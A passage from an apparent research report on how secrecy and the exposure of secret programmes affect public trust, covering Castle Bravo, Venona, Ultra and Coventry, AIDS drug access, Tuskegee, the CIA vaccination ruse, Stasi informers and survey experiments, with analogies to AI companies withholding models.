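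Because the administration dropped the broadcasts, nobody found out whether Oppenheimer or Humphrey was right. The nearest thing to a trial of their views came by accident on 1 March 1954, when Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, contaminated nearby atolls and a Japanese fishing boat. One of the commission's generals drew a diagram of what the same bomb would have done if it had gone off in Washington. In New York the radiation would have been enough to kill half the people fully exposed to it. The commission classified the diagram, and few people saw it.

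The Eisenhower administration did not issue a public statement on fallout until February 1955. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 235th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower saying on 3 February that the real answer was "an informed and disciplined citizenry". The *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), also from the State Department, shows that a week later Strauss reported cutting the passage on genetic damage because so little was known about it. Readers might have found it most important to learn how little was known. At one point the administration consulted the head of Coca-Cola about how to discuss fallout with the country, and he advised not discussing it at all.

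By Touran's account, the delay eroded public trust in the commission, although the State and Defense Departments had caused much of the delay without outsiders knowing. The commission lost more public confidence during the 1956 election. These are historians' judgements, not survey results, and people would have had good reason to be alarmed by fallout even if they had been told about it promptly. The distrust did not obviously spread to the rest of the government, since Eisenhower won that election easily.

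### Shils and suspicion of fellow citizens

The sociologist Edward Shils examined how secrecy affected people's opinions of one another. In *The Torment of Secrecy* (1956), he accepted that the Soviet threat was real and that there had been conspiracies. But he argued that the idea of hidden enemies shocked Americans more than it would have shocked Europeans, because Americans were used to conducting public affairs in the open. As Fukuyama explains in *The American Way of Secrecy*, Shils also thought Americans had a weaker sense of privacy and looser ties to the groups between themselves and the nation, so they looked to national symbols for their identity and tended to see things in absolute terms. The government responded to their fears with a classification system and loyalty checks, and Shils believed the checks "hurt the delicate tissue which binds our society together".

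In November 1953 a former congressional aide accused J. Robert Oppenheimer, the best-known advocate of telling the public the facts about atomic weapons, of being a Soviet agent. After a long hearing, the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew his security clearance in 1954, ending his official access to those facts.

Stronger evidence for Shils's argument came out long after he wrote. From 1946 the US Army decoded Soviet intelligence messages, in a project called Venona, and identified spies inside the American government. *Secrecy*, a history written for the Moynihan Commission in the 1990s, recounts that Moscow soon learned of the project from a spy in the Army's codebreaking agency. The American public did not learn of it until the 1980s, and apparently nobody told President Truman.

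Two historians quoted there, Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, think the silence polarised the argument about espionage. Anti-communists suspected the government of letting spies go free, while critics of the loyalty campaign suspected it of making scapegoats of people such as Julius Rosenberg. Publishing the messages could have settled at least part of the dispute. But Benson and Warner don't call the secrecy foolish, because during the Korean War any advantage in codebreaking seemed too valuable to give up, even one Moscow already knew about.

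It is hard to blame the suspicion on secrecy alone, because suspicion also led to secrecy. *Secrecy* traces much of the American classification system to fears of disloyalty that began in the First World War. Some of the suspicion was also justified. The physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing atomic secrets to the Soviets, and complete openness about the size of the stockpile would not have made that news less alarming.

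### Ultra and the Coventry story

Britain kept a much larger codebreaking secret, which aroused no suspicion for decades because hardly anyone outside knew about it. The secret was Ultra, the intelligence from German messages enciphered on machines such as Enigma. Thousands of people worked on it at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, and nearly all of them kept quiet after the war. The government wanted to protect methods that it could use against other countries. In 1945 British intelligence chiefs also worried about morale in Germany, where people who learned about Ultra would say they had not been fairly beaten, as many had said after 1918.

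The secret came out in English in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, an air force officer who had organised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret*. He wrote largely from memory, including about the German air raid on Coventry on 14 November 1940, which killed more than 500 people. He recalled that the city's name had appeared in a decoded message that afternoon and that Winston Churchill, the Prime Minister, had decided against evacuating it because that might have revealed the source. Anthony Cave Brown's *Bodyguard of Lies* (1975) said that Churchill had at least two days' notice.

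The records, which began to reach the public archives a few years later, don't support this. F. H. Hinsley and his colleagues used them for the official history, *British Intelligence in the Second World War*, whose first volume appeared in 1979. Ultra had revealed by 11 November that the Germans were planning a very large moonlight raid, but it had not identified Coventry as the target. A captured German airman had mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but air intelligence gave more weight to other evidence and thought London or the south-east more likely.

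Churchill evidently thought so too. On the afternoon of the raid he set off for the country, but he turned back after reading the latest report because he expected the bombers over London. That night he waited for them on the roof of the Air Ministry, which he would have had no reason to do if he were knowingly sacrificing Coventry.

By about three in the afternoon, British listeners had found that the radio beams guiding German bombers crossed over Coventry. This information didn't come from Ultra, so using it would not have exposed Ultra. The air force responded by sending up fighters and trying to jam the beams, but it had set the jammers to the wrong frequency. Nobody appears to have given the city a special warning in the few hours that remained, which is a fair criticism. The surviving papers attribute this to confusion and too little time, and none of them records a decision to protect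 a secret.

The story has survived anyway. A play on the subject opened in Coventry in 2008, and a 2012 episode of the BBC's *Sherlock* repeated the story as fact. Late disclosure probably helped it survive. The public heard the dramatic version first, from someone who had been close to events, and had to wait for the documents. Churchill had already died and could not reply. People had also just learned that their government had kept a major secret for thirty years, which made it more reasonable to believe that it had kept another.

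But earlier disclosure might not have prevented the Coventry story, because a leader choosing between saving a city and protecting a secret is a compelling story whenever the records are released. The United States revealed in 1945, during a congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor, that it had been reading Japanese diplomatic ciphers. Yet the theory that President Roosevelt knew about the attack and let it happen has lasted just as long as the Coventry story.

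When Ultra was disclosed in 1974, the public responded mostly with admiration, although no survey measured this, and Bletchley Park is now a popular museum. Ultra had been an extremely well-kept secret, so this response suggests that the depth of a secret does not alone determine how betrayed people feel when they learn of it. Ultra had helped to win a war that almost everyone in Britain supported, and it had been used against the enemy. A company that secretly used an AI model on its own customers for thirty years would be unlikely to get the same response.

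### Experimental AIDS drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withheld AIDS drugs openly. Since 1962, American law had required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. In practice this took years, and most people with AIDS in the 1980s would not live that long, so few Americans can have had a stronger reason to want a withheld technology. Patients knew the names of the drugs under study and could read the rules that restricted access to them.

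The regulator had good reasons for requiring trials. In the trial of AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, about half of the 282 patients received a placebo. Nineteen patients on placebo died, compared with one on AZT, and the result convinced doctors within months. Many patients also imported a Japanese drug called dextran sulfate, but researchers then found that the body barely absorbed it when swallowed. Without trials, nobody could have known which drug worked. But a dying patient in the placebo group made a great sacrifice so that others could learn this.

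On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand demonstrators surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland. Police arrested about 175 of them. The organisers, from the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), had studied the approval process and brought a detailed list of demands. These included faster approval, an end to placebo trials and access to trials for groups that researchers tended to leave out.

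Within two weeks of the protest, the FDA published rules to speed up the approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. The agency had already been working on the rules since the summer, at the request of Vice President George Bush's task force on deregulation. It had also let some seriously ill patients take unapproved drugs since 1987. The protest's influence is easier to see in the "parallel track" that Anthony Fauci, who led the government's AIDS research, backed in 1989. Under it, patients who could not join a trial could get a drug while the trial went on. More than 20,000 people received the drug ddI this way before its approval in 1991.

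Openness did not prevent anger. If anything, it made it possible for the AIDS activists to organise, because they knew which agency to blame, which rule to attack and what to ask for. The officials they picketed were able to give them part of what they wanted. People subjected to covert use lack this advantage. In the Tuskegee study, American government doctors secretly left men's syphilis untreated, and the men could not protest against something they didn't know about.

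Even here, some information was withheld. The FDA's rules barred it from confirming that a company was testing a drug unless the company had already said so, and patients had trouble finding trials to join. In November 1988 Congress ordered the government to set up a public registry of AIDS trials. Some of the anger was therefore about a lack of information. It also had sources unrelated to drug approval, above all the belief that the government had ignored the epidemic because so many of the dying were gay men.

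Wider access redirected activists' resentment more than it ended it. In 1989 activists disrupted trading at the New York Stock Exchange over the price of AZT, which the manufacturer cut by a fifth a few days later. More surprisingly, some activists changed their view of evidence. In 1994 a group that had grown out of ACT UP asked the FDA not to approve a new drug, saquinavir, too quickly, because early approvals had left doctors and patients unsure of what worked. Other activists were furious. People who had once demanded drugs without delay had spent several years on research committees, and some had come to share the regulator's worry. That would probably not have happened if the regulator had kept its reasons secret.

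How much of this applies to AI depends on who bears the risk. A patient who takes a bad drug mostly harms themselves, so a regulator can reasonably give desperate patients early access. A model that can break into computer systems also endangers people who don't use it. Companies can still explain why they are withholding a model and respond to people who object, but they may not be able to resolve the objections by giving those people access.

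### What cases can and cannot show

Historical cases are good for establishing the order of events, which is often enough to rule out a popular story. Churchill's return to London counts heavily against the Coventry legend. The FDA was drafting its new rules in the summer before the protest, so the protest can't have been their only cause. Private papers can also reveal motives that a 1953 opinion poll could not have, such as the Operation Candor planners' view of candour as a tool.

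Historical cases can also make a mechanism plausible. Oppenheimer described how secrecy silences careful people, and in the Venona case, two political camps missing the same evidence formed opposite suspicions. Researchers can look for either pattern elsewhere, including among people debating unreleased AI models.

These cases do not show how large any effect was. Nobody interviewed the same Americans before and after the Atomic Energy Act, or asked people in Coventry how much they trusted the government before and after 1974. Even with such surveys, it would be hard to separate distrust caused by the delayed fallout statement from fear of the fallout. The best comparison here for judging what would have happened otherwise is between Ultra, which stayed secret for decades, and the American codebreaking revealed in 1945, but the two cases differ in the country, the attack and the politics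 as well as in the date of disclosure.

The sample is also biased toward famous cases. Historians can study only secrets that came out, and they write mostly about the ones that caused trouble. Patients who accepted the FDA's reasons and stayed at home left few records, as did disclosures that nobody minded. Famous cases therefore tend to make secrecy look more harmful than it usually is, unless the worst secrets have never come out. A better estimate would need a secret exposed at a time unrelated to the public's mood.

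## What happened to trust after secret programmes were exposed

Economists have estimated how three secret programmes affected people's trust and behaviour. In the United States, government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for forty years. In Pakistan, the CIA used a vaccination campaign as cover in its hunt for Osama bin Laden. In East Germany, the secret police recruited ordinary citizens to inform on their friends and colleagues. All three were covert uses that wronged particular people, so they are imperfect guides to the effects of merely withholding an AI model. But unlike the atomic and codebreaking cases, they have comparison groups and a lot of data.

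### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose men in one town saw a doctor 4 times a year before a scandal and 3.5 times after it. The scandal might have caused the drop, or visits might have been changing everywhere. In another town, where nobody heard of the scandal, visits rose from 5 to 5.3 over the same years. If visits in the first town would also have risen by 0.3 without the scandal, then the scandal reduced them by 0.8 a year. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one group's change from another's. The two towns don't need to start with the same number of visits.

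The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which nobody can observe. Researchers usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. *Nothing to See Here?* (Bilinski and Hatfield, 2018) criticises the usual form of this check, in which researchers treat the earlier trends as parallel if they find no statistically significant difference between them. With only a few years of noisy data, they can easily miss a real difference. Even if the trends were parallel, something else may have happened to one group at the same time as the event.

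### Tuskegee

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 600 poor Black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. Roughly two thirds of them had syphilis, and the doctors wanted to see how the disease progressed without treatment. They told the men they had "bad blood" and let them believe they were getting care. By the mid-1940s penicillin was the standard treatment, but the doctors withheld it. Some of the men got it anyway, as White (2020) notes in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*. Jean Heller of the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, and it stopped that year.

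The study was kept secret from the men in it but not from the medical profession. According to *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events*, the researchers had published updates on their findings in a medical journal. The wrongdoing was already decades old when the public found out in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tested whether the news drove Black men away from doctors. They expected the strongest reaction from people who most resembled the victims and lived closest to them. This let them add a third difference to the usual two. Take the change in Black men's doctor visits after 1972 and subtract the change in white men's. Do this near Tuskegee and again far away, then subtract the far result from the near one. With invented numbers, if the first step gives a loss of 0.8 visits near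 Tuskegee and 0.2 far away, the estimate is a loss of 0.6. (They actually treated distance as a continuous scale, but the logic is the same.)

The extra step accounts for anything that affected Black men equally across the country, or all men in one place. It also relaxes the assumption of parallel trends, which did not hold because Black men's death rates had been falling towards white men's before 1972. The triple comparison assumes only that, without the exposure, the gap between the two groups would have changed in the same way near Tuskegee and far from it. Alsan and Wanamaker then repeated the comparison with Black women in place of white men, to account for local changes that affected all Black people, such as a clinic closing.

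They studied people aged 45 to 74, for whom regular care matters most. A standard deviation of distance from Tuskegee was about 680 kilometres in their survey data and 810 in the death records. For each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, they estimated these changes among older Black men after 1972:

- They had 1.29 fewer contacts with a doctor each year, using white men as the comparison, or 0.97 fewer using Black women. That is a fall of 20% to 30%.
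- Their chance of going into hospital in a given year fell by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points, but they spent more nights there, which would fit men waiting until they were sicker.
- Their death rate rose by about 3.5% compared with white men and about 7% compared with Black women.

Alsan and Wanamaker calculated from the death rates that the news had shortened Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980. The journal version, Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), puts the loss at up to 1.5 years.

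Several other findings fit this explanation. Black women showed no similar change compared with white women, and neither did young boys. Deaths from violence did not follow the pattern. Black men near Tuskegee became slightly more likely to visit a dentist, so they weren't avoiding every kind of care. Poorer and less educated men, who had more in common with the victims, reacted more strongly.

Black men who had never served in the military also reacted more than veterans. In an appendix, Alsan and Wanamaker (2017) explain this with Bayes' rule, which also shows how a discovered secret should change trust in an institution. Veterans had usually met military doctors when they were young. Someone who has already been treated well has their own evidence, so one piece of bad news changes their trust less. In the simple version of the model, one good experience and one piece of bad news cancel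 exactly.

### Doubts about the Tuskegee estimates

The earlier trends in doctor visits are hard to check because the survey data cover only three years before 1972. In one of those years, 1969, the relationship between distance and visits already differed significantly from 1972's. The evidence from death records looks better. When Alsan and Wanamaker ran a test that treated 1970 as the year the news came out, they found no effect of distance on deaths, though this test also uses only four years of data.

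Another check was to rerun the analysis as if the scandal had happened in each of 49 other states. For doctor visits, the effect for Tuskegee was larger than for 92% of those states. About four unrelated states therefore showed an effect at least as large, which makes the evidence suggestive but not strong. The result for deaths was stronger when comparing Black men with Black women, with a larger effect for Tuskegee than for 98% of the alternatives.

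The Incidental Economist's *Did Infamous Tuskegee Study Cause Lasting Mistrust of Doctors Among Blacks?* points out another problem with geography, which is that a circle around Macon County covers almost exactly the Deep South, where Black men's health could have worsened for many reasons. Alsan and Wanamaker partly answer this, because the effect on deaths holds when they use only Southern data. The effect on doctor visits stays about the same size but is no longer statistically significant. They also left Los Angeles and San Francisco out of the distance analysis because distance didn't seem to work well as a measure for those cities. This is a little worrying, since most Black people in the West lived there. But they got similar results with both cities included when they replaced distance with the share of a place's Black migrants who had come from Alabama.

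The evidence on trust itself is the weakest. The survey used to measure it first asked about trust in doctors in 1998, 26 years after the news. Black men were more likely to distrust their doctor's judgement the closer they lived to Tuskegee, by 9 percentage points per standard deviation of proximity relative to white men and 12 relative to Black women. But nobody had asked the question before 1972, so these men might have been just as distrustful before the news. Black men in Alabama may well have had other reasons to distrust white doctors.

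The economist Robert Kaestner makes the most serious criticism of Alsan and Wanamaker's work in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He re-examined the data and concluded that they had relied on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods. He accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black people distrust doctors, but finds no credible evidence that it raised Black men's mortality. Econ Journal Watch (2024), which published the critique, invited Alsan and Wanamaker to reply in a later issue, but no reply seems to have appeared. When an earlier, milder complaint held that they made too much of one event, they told The Incidental Economist that they were not "assigning full blame to a single event".

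The mortality estimate was always harder to accept than the estimated fall in doctor visits. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research finding that a new community health centre cut adult deaths by up to 2%. News of the scandal would have to raise deaths by more, per standard deviation of distance, than a new health centre lowers them. That is possible, because the scandal could keep people away from every doctor and not just one clinic, but it would be a large effect for a newspaper story. The figure of 1.5 years is best treated as disputed. However, Kaestner concludes that the evidence is missing, which does not show that the exposure did no harm, and a fall in doctor visits remains plausible.

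Surveys of people's willingness to join medical research give a different picture. According to the history site Bunk, the epidemiologist Ralph Katz and his colleagues surveyed thousands of people in seven cities, including Tuskegee. Black respondents were twice as wary of medical research as white respondents but just as willing to take part, and those who knew about the Tuskegee study were no less willing than those who didn't. This counts against the popular belief that the scandal is why Black Americans stay out of medical trials. It is weaker evidence about doctor visits in the 1970s, partly because distrust can outlast the memory of its cause. The Pew Research Center found that 78% of Black adults had heard the idea that researchers experiment on Black people without their knowledge or consent, which someone can absorb without knowing about Tuskegee.

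Alsan and Wanamaker's method measures only the difference between Black men who lived near Tuskegee and those who lived farther away, so it would not detect a loss of trust that the news caused equally everywhere. Their estimate could therefore be too low as well as too high.

### The CIA's vaccination ruse in Pakistan

By the summer of 2010 the CIA suspected that bin Laden was living in a walled compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It wanted DNA from the children there to compare with his sister's, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired local health workers and started giving hepatitis B vaccine in March 2011. The health workers didn't know what the campaign was for. They began in a poor neighbourhood and after a few weeks moved to the rich suburb where the compound stood. It is still unclear whether they got any DNA. American forces killed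 bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* exposed the ruse on 11 July.

The Pakistani Taliban immediately used the story to accuse vaccinators of being CIA agents, and said the polio campaign was a plot to sterilise Muslims.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, used household records of children's vaccinations to measure the effect of the exposure. They compared older children with younger ones, who had lived more of their early months after the exposure. They then compared this difference between districts with high and low support for Islamist parties, whose voters tended to sympathise with the Taliban. The alliance of these parties won 3% of the national vote in 2008 but more than 20% in some districts.

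Vaccination fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the estimate, in a district at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to one at the 10th percentile. This is the extra fall in the most Islamist districts compared with the least Islamist ones, not the total fall in those districts or the fall across Pakistan. If parents everywhere had become slightly more suspicious of vaccinators, the figure would not include the resulting drop in vaccination.

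Distrust seems to explain the fall in vaccination better than health workers avoiding dangerous districts does. The Taliban did block vaccination in some places in 2012, but official records showed that vaccination drives had not become less intense in the districts with more Islamist support. Parents in those districts also became less likely to take a sick child to a qualified doctor and more likely to use an informal one, so their distrust seems to have extended beyond vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimated that each standard deviation increase in Islamist support led to 0.8 more polio cases per district, enough to double the average.

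It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the ruse and how much from the propaganda. Both began at nearly the same time, and Islamist support, used to measure how strongly a district should react, also indicates how many people would believe the Taliban. Several findings point to the propaganda. The fall was concentrated in districts where many people did not follow or trust the mainstream media, and it was larger where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news from religious leaders. It was also larger for girls than for boys, which fits a rumour that the vaccine would sterilise girls, whereas the news about the CIA alone would have given parents no reason to treat sons and daughters differently.

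But the propaganda probably worked better because of the ruse. The claim that vaccinators might be spies had become true in at least one case, so parents could reasonably wonder what else was true. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite accounts in which the ruse set off the distrust and the propaganda intensified it. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to study a place where people heard about the ruse but not the Taliban's version of it, or a propaganda campaign with no real scandal behind it.

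The American raid may also have contributed. It came two months before the exposure, and many parents who heard about the ruse would already have been angry about the raid. Children born in the same month lived through both events, so comparing children by date of birth does little to separate the effects of the two.

### Stasi informers in East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s about 1% of the population worked for it as unofficial informers, who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on the people around them.

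Comparing trust in places with many and few informers can't by itself show whether the spying damaged trust. The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already hostile to the state, in which case low trust would have caused the spying. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) avoids this problem by using differences between the Stasi's district offices. East Germany had 15 administrative districts, most of them created in 1952 by a rather chaotic process. The districts had no power to make laws and carried out orders from Berlin. But each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, and some relied on informers much more heavily than others.

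Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which should have had much the same economy, culture and laws, but different Stasi offices in charge of them. Even so, one county might have had more informers for some local reason, such as a factory with a history of strikes. So for each county they calculated the average density of informers in the other counties of the same district, and used only the part of the county's own density that this average could predict. A factory in one county can't affect the average for the others, so the predicted part should reflect the habits of the district office. Economists call the average an instrumental variable, meaning something that changes the cause under study but affects the outcome in no other way.

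The outcome data come from a large German household survey and cover the years after reunification in 1990. An increase of one standard deviation in the density of informers, equal to more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. This is a small effect, which would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 46th percentile. The same increase made people more inclined to repay bad treatment in kind, by 0.18 of a standard deviation, less interested in politics and less likely to say they would vote. It also reduced monthly income by €84 and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. The loss of trust came before the economic losses, as would be expected if distrust made people poorer.

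The estimates grew as Lichter and colleagues made the comparison stricter. This is reassuring, because if bias had made heavily watched places look distrustful, the estimates should have shrunk. The main remaining worry is that district offices might have differed in something besides informers. A district with a zealous Stasi office may also have had zealous party officials, who could have run its schools and factories more harshly even without making laws. Lichter and colleagues found that lower education explained much of the loss in income and linked this to distrust, but a harsh regime can also keep people out of university whether or not they are distrustful.

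This study answers a different question from the other two. East Germans knew that the Stasi had informers but usually not who they were, so its network was a shallow secret. After 1990, people all over the country gained the chance to find out at the same time which of their friends had reported on them. Lichter and colleagues compare areas with more spying to areas with less, and have no survey from before 1990 to show when trust fell. The loss of trust may therefore have come from caution people learned while the Stasi was still watching, or from betrayal they felt once they could read their files.

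### Secrets that never come out

In Tuskegee and Pakistan, comparing behaviour before and after exposure separates the effect of the wrong from the effect of the public learning about it. The Tuskegee doctors had been wronging the men for forty years when the news broke, so a sudden change in other people's behaviour in 1972 must have come from the news or from something else that happened that year. But the public learned at the same time what the doctors had done and that they had hidden it from the men, and the data cannot show which of these kept people away from hospitals. If the Public Health Service had announced in 1932 that it would leave poor Black men untreated, people would have had good reason to distrust it even without secrecy.

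The record lacks the cases needed to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of harm. Researchers would need a harmful programme that was open from the start, and a harmless one that officials hid and someone later exposed. The second kind rarely appears in the data because few people leak harmless secrets and few newspapers print them, so these studies are skewed towards harmful secrets, as are the famous historical cases.

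A larger gap in the data is the lack of evidence on secrets that were never exposed. Researchers have no date on which to look for a change and don't know which people to compare. Unexposed programmes may even distort the comparisons researchers do make, since a district that looks unaffected by one programme may contain another that nobody has heard of. Researchers can therefore estimate the harm from exposure but not the harm from a policy of secrecy, which depends on how often secrets come out. Suppose that exposing a vaccination ruse cuts vaccination by 20%. If one ruse in ten comes to light, the average reduction is 2% per ruse, and if nine in ten do, it is 18%. Researchers can't calculate the actual average because nobody knows how many other ruses there have been.

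An unexposed Tuskegee study would still have killed the men in it, but the records would show only ordinary illness.

### What could apply to a withheld AI model

The numbers from these studies would be a poor guide to what would happen if a company secretly built a very capable model, harmed no one with it, and an employee then leaked its existence. Alsan and Wanamaker's design depends on people identifying with the victims, and this case has none. It would also lack the betrayal by friends that made the Stasi so corrosive, unless the company were using the model to watch people. Even then, reactions to Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance would probably be a better guide than the Stasi, since they also come from a democracy.

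The Tuskegee study is partly comparable to a company hiding a model, because the doctors withheld penicillin that would have helped the men. If the model could have found treatments, sick people might feel that the company had left them to suffer. But the doctors singled out particular men, lied to them, and let the disease run its course while other patients got the drug. A company that gives its model to nobody has not singled anyone out, so the comparison would fit better if it had quietly given the model to a few favoured customers.

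The Pakistani evidence on propaganda seems the most likely to apply to a hidden AI model, because it doesn't depend on the secret having hurt anybody. Abbottabad's children received real vaccine, although apparently as part of a campaign designed to get their DNA, and the worst damage came from false claims that the true story had made more believable. After a leak about a hidden model, someone could similarly claim that the company had been using it to manipulate elections, and the company's denial would be less credible than before the leak. The claim would spread most easily among people who already disliked the company and didn't follow mainstream news. A company that had announced the model would be in a better position to answer, though people could still invent stories about how it was using the model.

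The damage might also reach organisations that had done nothing wrong. In Pakistan, parents turned away from doctors who had no connection with the CIA. In the United States, Black men apparently avoided doctors in general but not dentists, so the distrust may have spread only to institutions that resembled the guilty one. By analogy, a leak about one AI company might reduce trust in other AI companies, and perhaps in hospitals that use their models, more than in unrelated institutions. Personal experience could soften the effect, as it seems to have done for Black veterans, because someone who has used a company's products for years without trouble can weigh that experience against the news.

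Little of this applies when a company announces that it is withholding a model, because no one is exposing a secret. People may still resent the decision, but the Tuskegee and Pakistani studies measure how people reacted to learning of something they had not known about.

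## Experiments on secrecy and disclosure

Experiments can separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the harm it hides, which studies of exposed programmes could not do. Experimenters describe the same act to randomly assigned groups and tell only some of them that it was secret. Most of these experiments use vignettes, short written scenarios that people read and rate. Political scientists have used this method to study covert operations and secret negotiations, and management researchers have run similar experiments about people who admit to using AI.

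### Why secret information looks better

Secrecy can make people trust information more. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014), in *The Secrecy Heuristic*, showed this in three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, 97 Americans evaluated four foreign politicians running for office, and gave more weight to information they believed was secret.

In the second experiment, the researchers took two real policy papers from 1995 that disagreed about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries, and described one, chosen at random, as formerly classified. Most readers thought that paper was more accurate and better reasoned, according to a passage Schneier quotes in *Secret Information Is More Trusted*. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey 2013) gives average ratings of 7.46 for secret papers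 and 6.93 for public ones on a scale from 1 to 11, a gap of about a twentieth of the scale. In the third experiment, people also thought better of others' decisions when these were based on secret information.

Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, objected that preferring secret information is a bias only if secret information is usually less reliable than public information. This is a fair point outside the experiment, since officials sometimes classify information because it is valuable. In the second experiment, though, the paper people thought had been secret was chosen at random, and they had both papers in front of them.

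The effect may help explain why, as Oppenheimer observed, responsible people keep quiet about a subject when they think somebody else knows more. If they overrate classified information, they will defer too much to those who have it. But participants in these experiments were rating secrets that had been disclosed to them, so the results are only weak evidence about how far people trust an institution that is still refusing to share information.

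### Success outweighs secrecy in covert operations

Covert action looks very unpopular in American polls. In a 2012 poll, more people favoured open military action to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon than favoured covert action. People who oppose covert action may object to the secrecy, or they may expect it to fail or to involve ugly methods.

Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, ran three survey experiments in November 2018, each with 1,000 US adults. Participants read about two fictional crises, one involving a dictator who tortured his people and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The US government intervened in both, but kept only one intervention "completely secret from the American public". Participants rated their approval of each operation from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had worked.

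| Experiment | Loss of approval from secrecy, before people knew the outcome | The same loss after they knew it | Gain in approval from success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government sends either troops or money and weapons | 0.60 | 0.16 | 1.20 |
| 2. Government sends troops, in some versions against public opinion | 0.57 | 0.29 | 1.21 |
| 3. Experts agree that secrecy won't affect the outcome | 0.89 | 0.55 | 1.19 |

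Before people in the first experiment knew the outcome, they rated open operations 4.2 on average, just above neutral, and secret ones 3.6, just below it. After they knew, they rated a secret success about a point higher than an open failure. Myrick concludes that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency and care much more about results. Asking people twice might have drawn their attention to the outcome, so Myrick repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 adults who read everything before giving a single rating, and secrecy mattered even less to them.

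People minded secrecy most when it served no purpose. In the third experiment, more than half of the loss remained even after participants learned how the operation had ended. Myrick had also expected secrecy to cause a larger loss when the government sent troops or ignored opposition from more than 80% of the public, but found no evidence for either.

Success might not have outweighed secrecy by so much if people had read about a more modest success. In the successful version of the story, the dictator had gone and the country was stable within a year. No Americans had died, though there were many civilian casualties. Even people who approved of the operation might believe the government less next time.

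### Secret negotiations with uncertain results

Secrecy did more damage in a German experiment. Juhl and Hilpert (2019), in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, asked 2,575 people, chosen to represent the German population, about an imaginary agreement between the European Union and Australia. Half read about a trade agreement and half about an environmental one. In each half, a third read nothing about how the agreement was negotiated, a third read that the negotiators had put every proposal online immediately, and a third read that the public had seen only the results, after the talks ended. Within each half, the agreement was the same for all three groups.

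On average, reading about secrecy made people about 16 percentage points less likely to rate the agreement favourably. Because one group read nothing about the process, Juhl and Hilpert could measure the effects of secrecy and openness separately. For the environmental agreement, secrecy lowered favourable ratings by 20 points from a baseline of 76%, and openness made no difference. For the trade agreement, which had a baseline of 44%, secrecy lowered favourable ratings by about 9 points and openness raised them by 11.

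This seems to contradict Myrick, but the two experiments differ in what people knew. Myrick's readers learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed. The Germans who read about the trade agreement learned that the economy would probably benefit and that environmental groups feared more air pollution, so they still had to guess whether the agreement was good overall. Secrecy is some evidence that it wasn't, because unobserved negotiators can more easily make unwelcome concessions. Juhl and Hilpert offer a similar explanation, though they acknowledge that they can't examine the mechanism directly.

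If this is right, secrecy does the most damage when people can't judge the results for themselves. Outsiders are usually in that position with an unreleased AI model. The German result is also striking because the secrecy was mild. People knew the talks were happening and could read the whole agreement at the end.

### Reasons, leaks and broken rules

Public acceptance of secrecy also depends on the reason for it. In *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) varied the justification a government gave for negotiating in secret. American adults generally disliked secrecy, but they found it more acceptable when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less acceptable when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. Kant's publicity test would lead to a similar distinction.

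Real governments, however, choose which reason to give. A minister who wants to avoid criticism can say that the talks involve sensitive information, and citizens can't check this, as Sagar pointed out. The experiment shows which reasons people accept, so dishonest officials could use its findings too.

Officials can also release selected parts of a secret anonymously. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024), which reports two experiments on nationally representative samples, found that messages from anonymous officials could raise support for covert action more than messages from named ones. Whichever party they supported, people seemed to infer from the anonymous messages that the operation was going well. This effect may be related to the secrecy heuristic, since a leak sounds like genuine inside information. Partial disclosure can therefore increase support without making people better informed,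 much as the planners of Operation Candor hoped to do with selected facts.

In *Documents and democracy*, Maxey and Butler (2025) varied whether the White House had handled top secret documents correctly. The public generally tolerated secrecy, but evidence of mishandling lowered both approval of the president and confidence in democratic institutions. Confidence in institutions is closer to morale than anything Myrick measured. However, mishandling documents is different from hiding them, and a president might lose support simply for being careless.

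### The penalty for admitting to AI use

Experiments on AI disclosure concern a smaller kind of secret, which is whether someone used AI to do a piece of work. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that people and organisations who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who did not. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, puts the number of participants at over 5,000 and gives some of the sizes:

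- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
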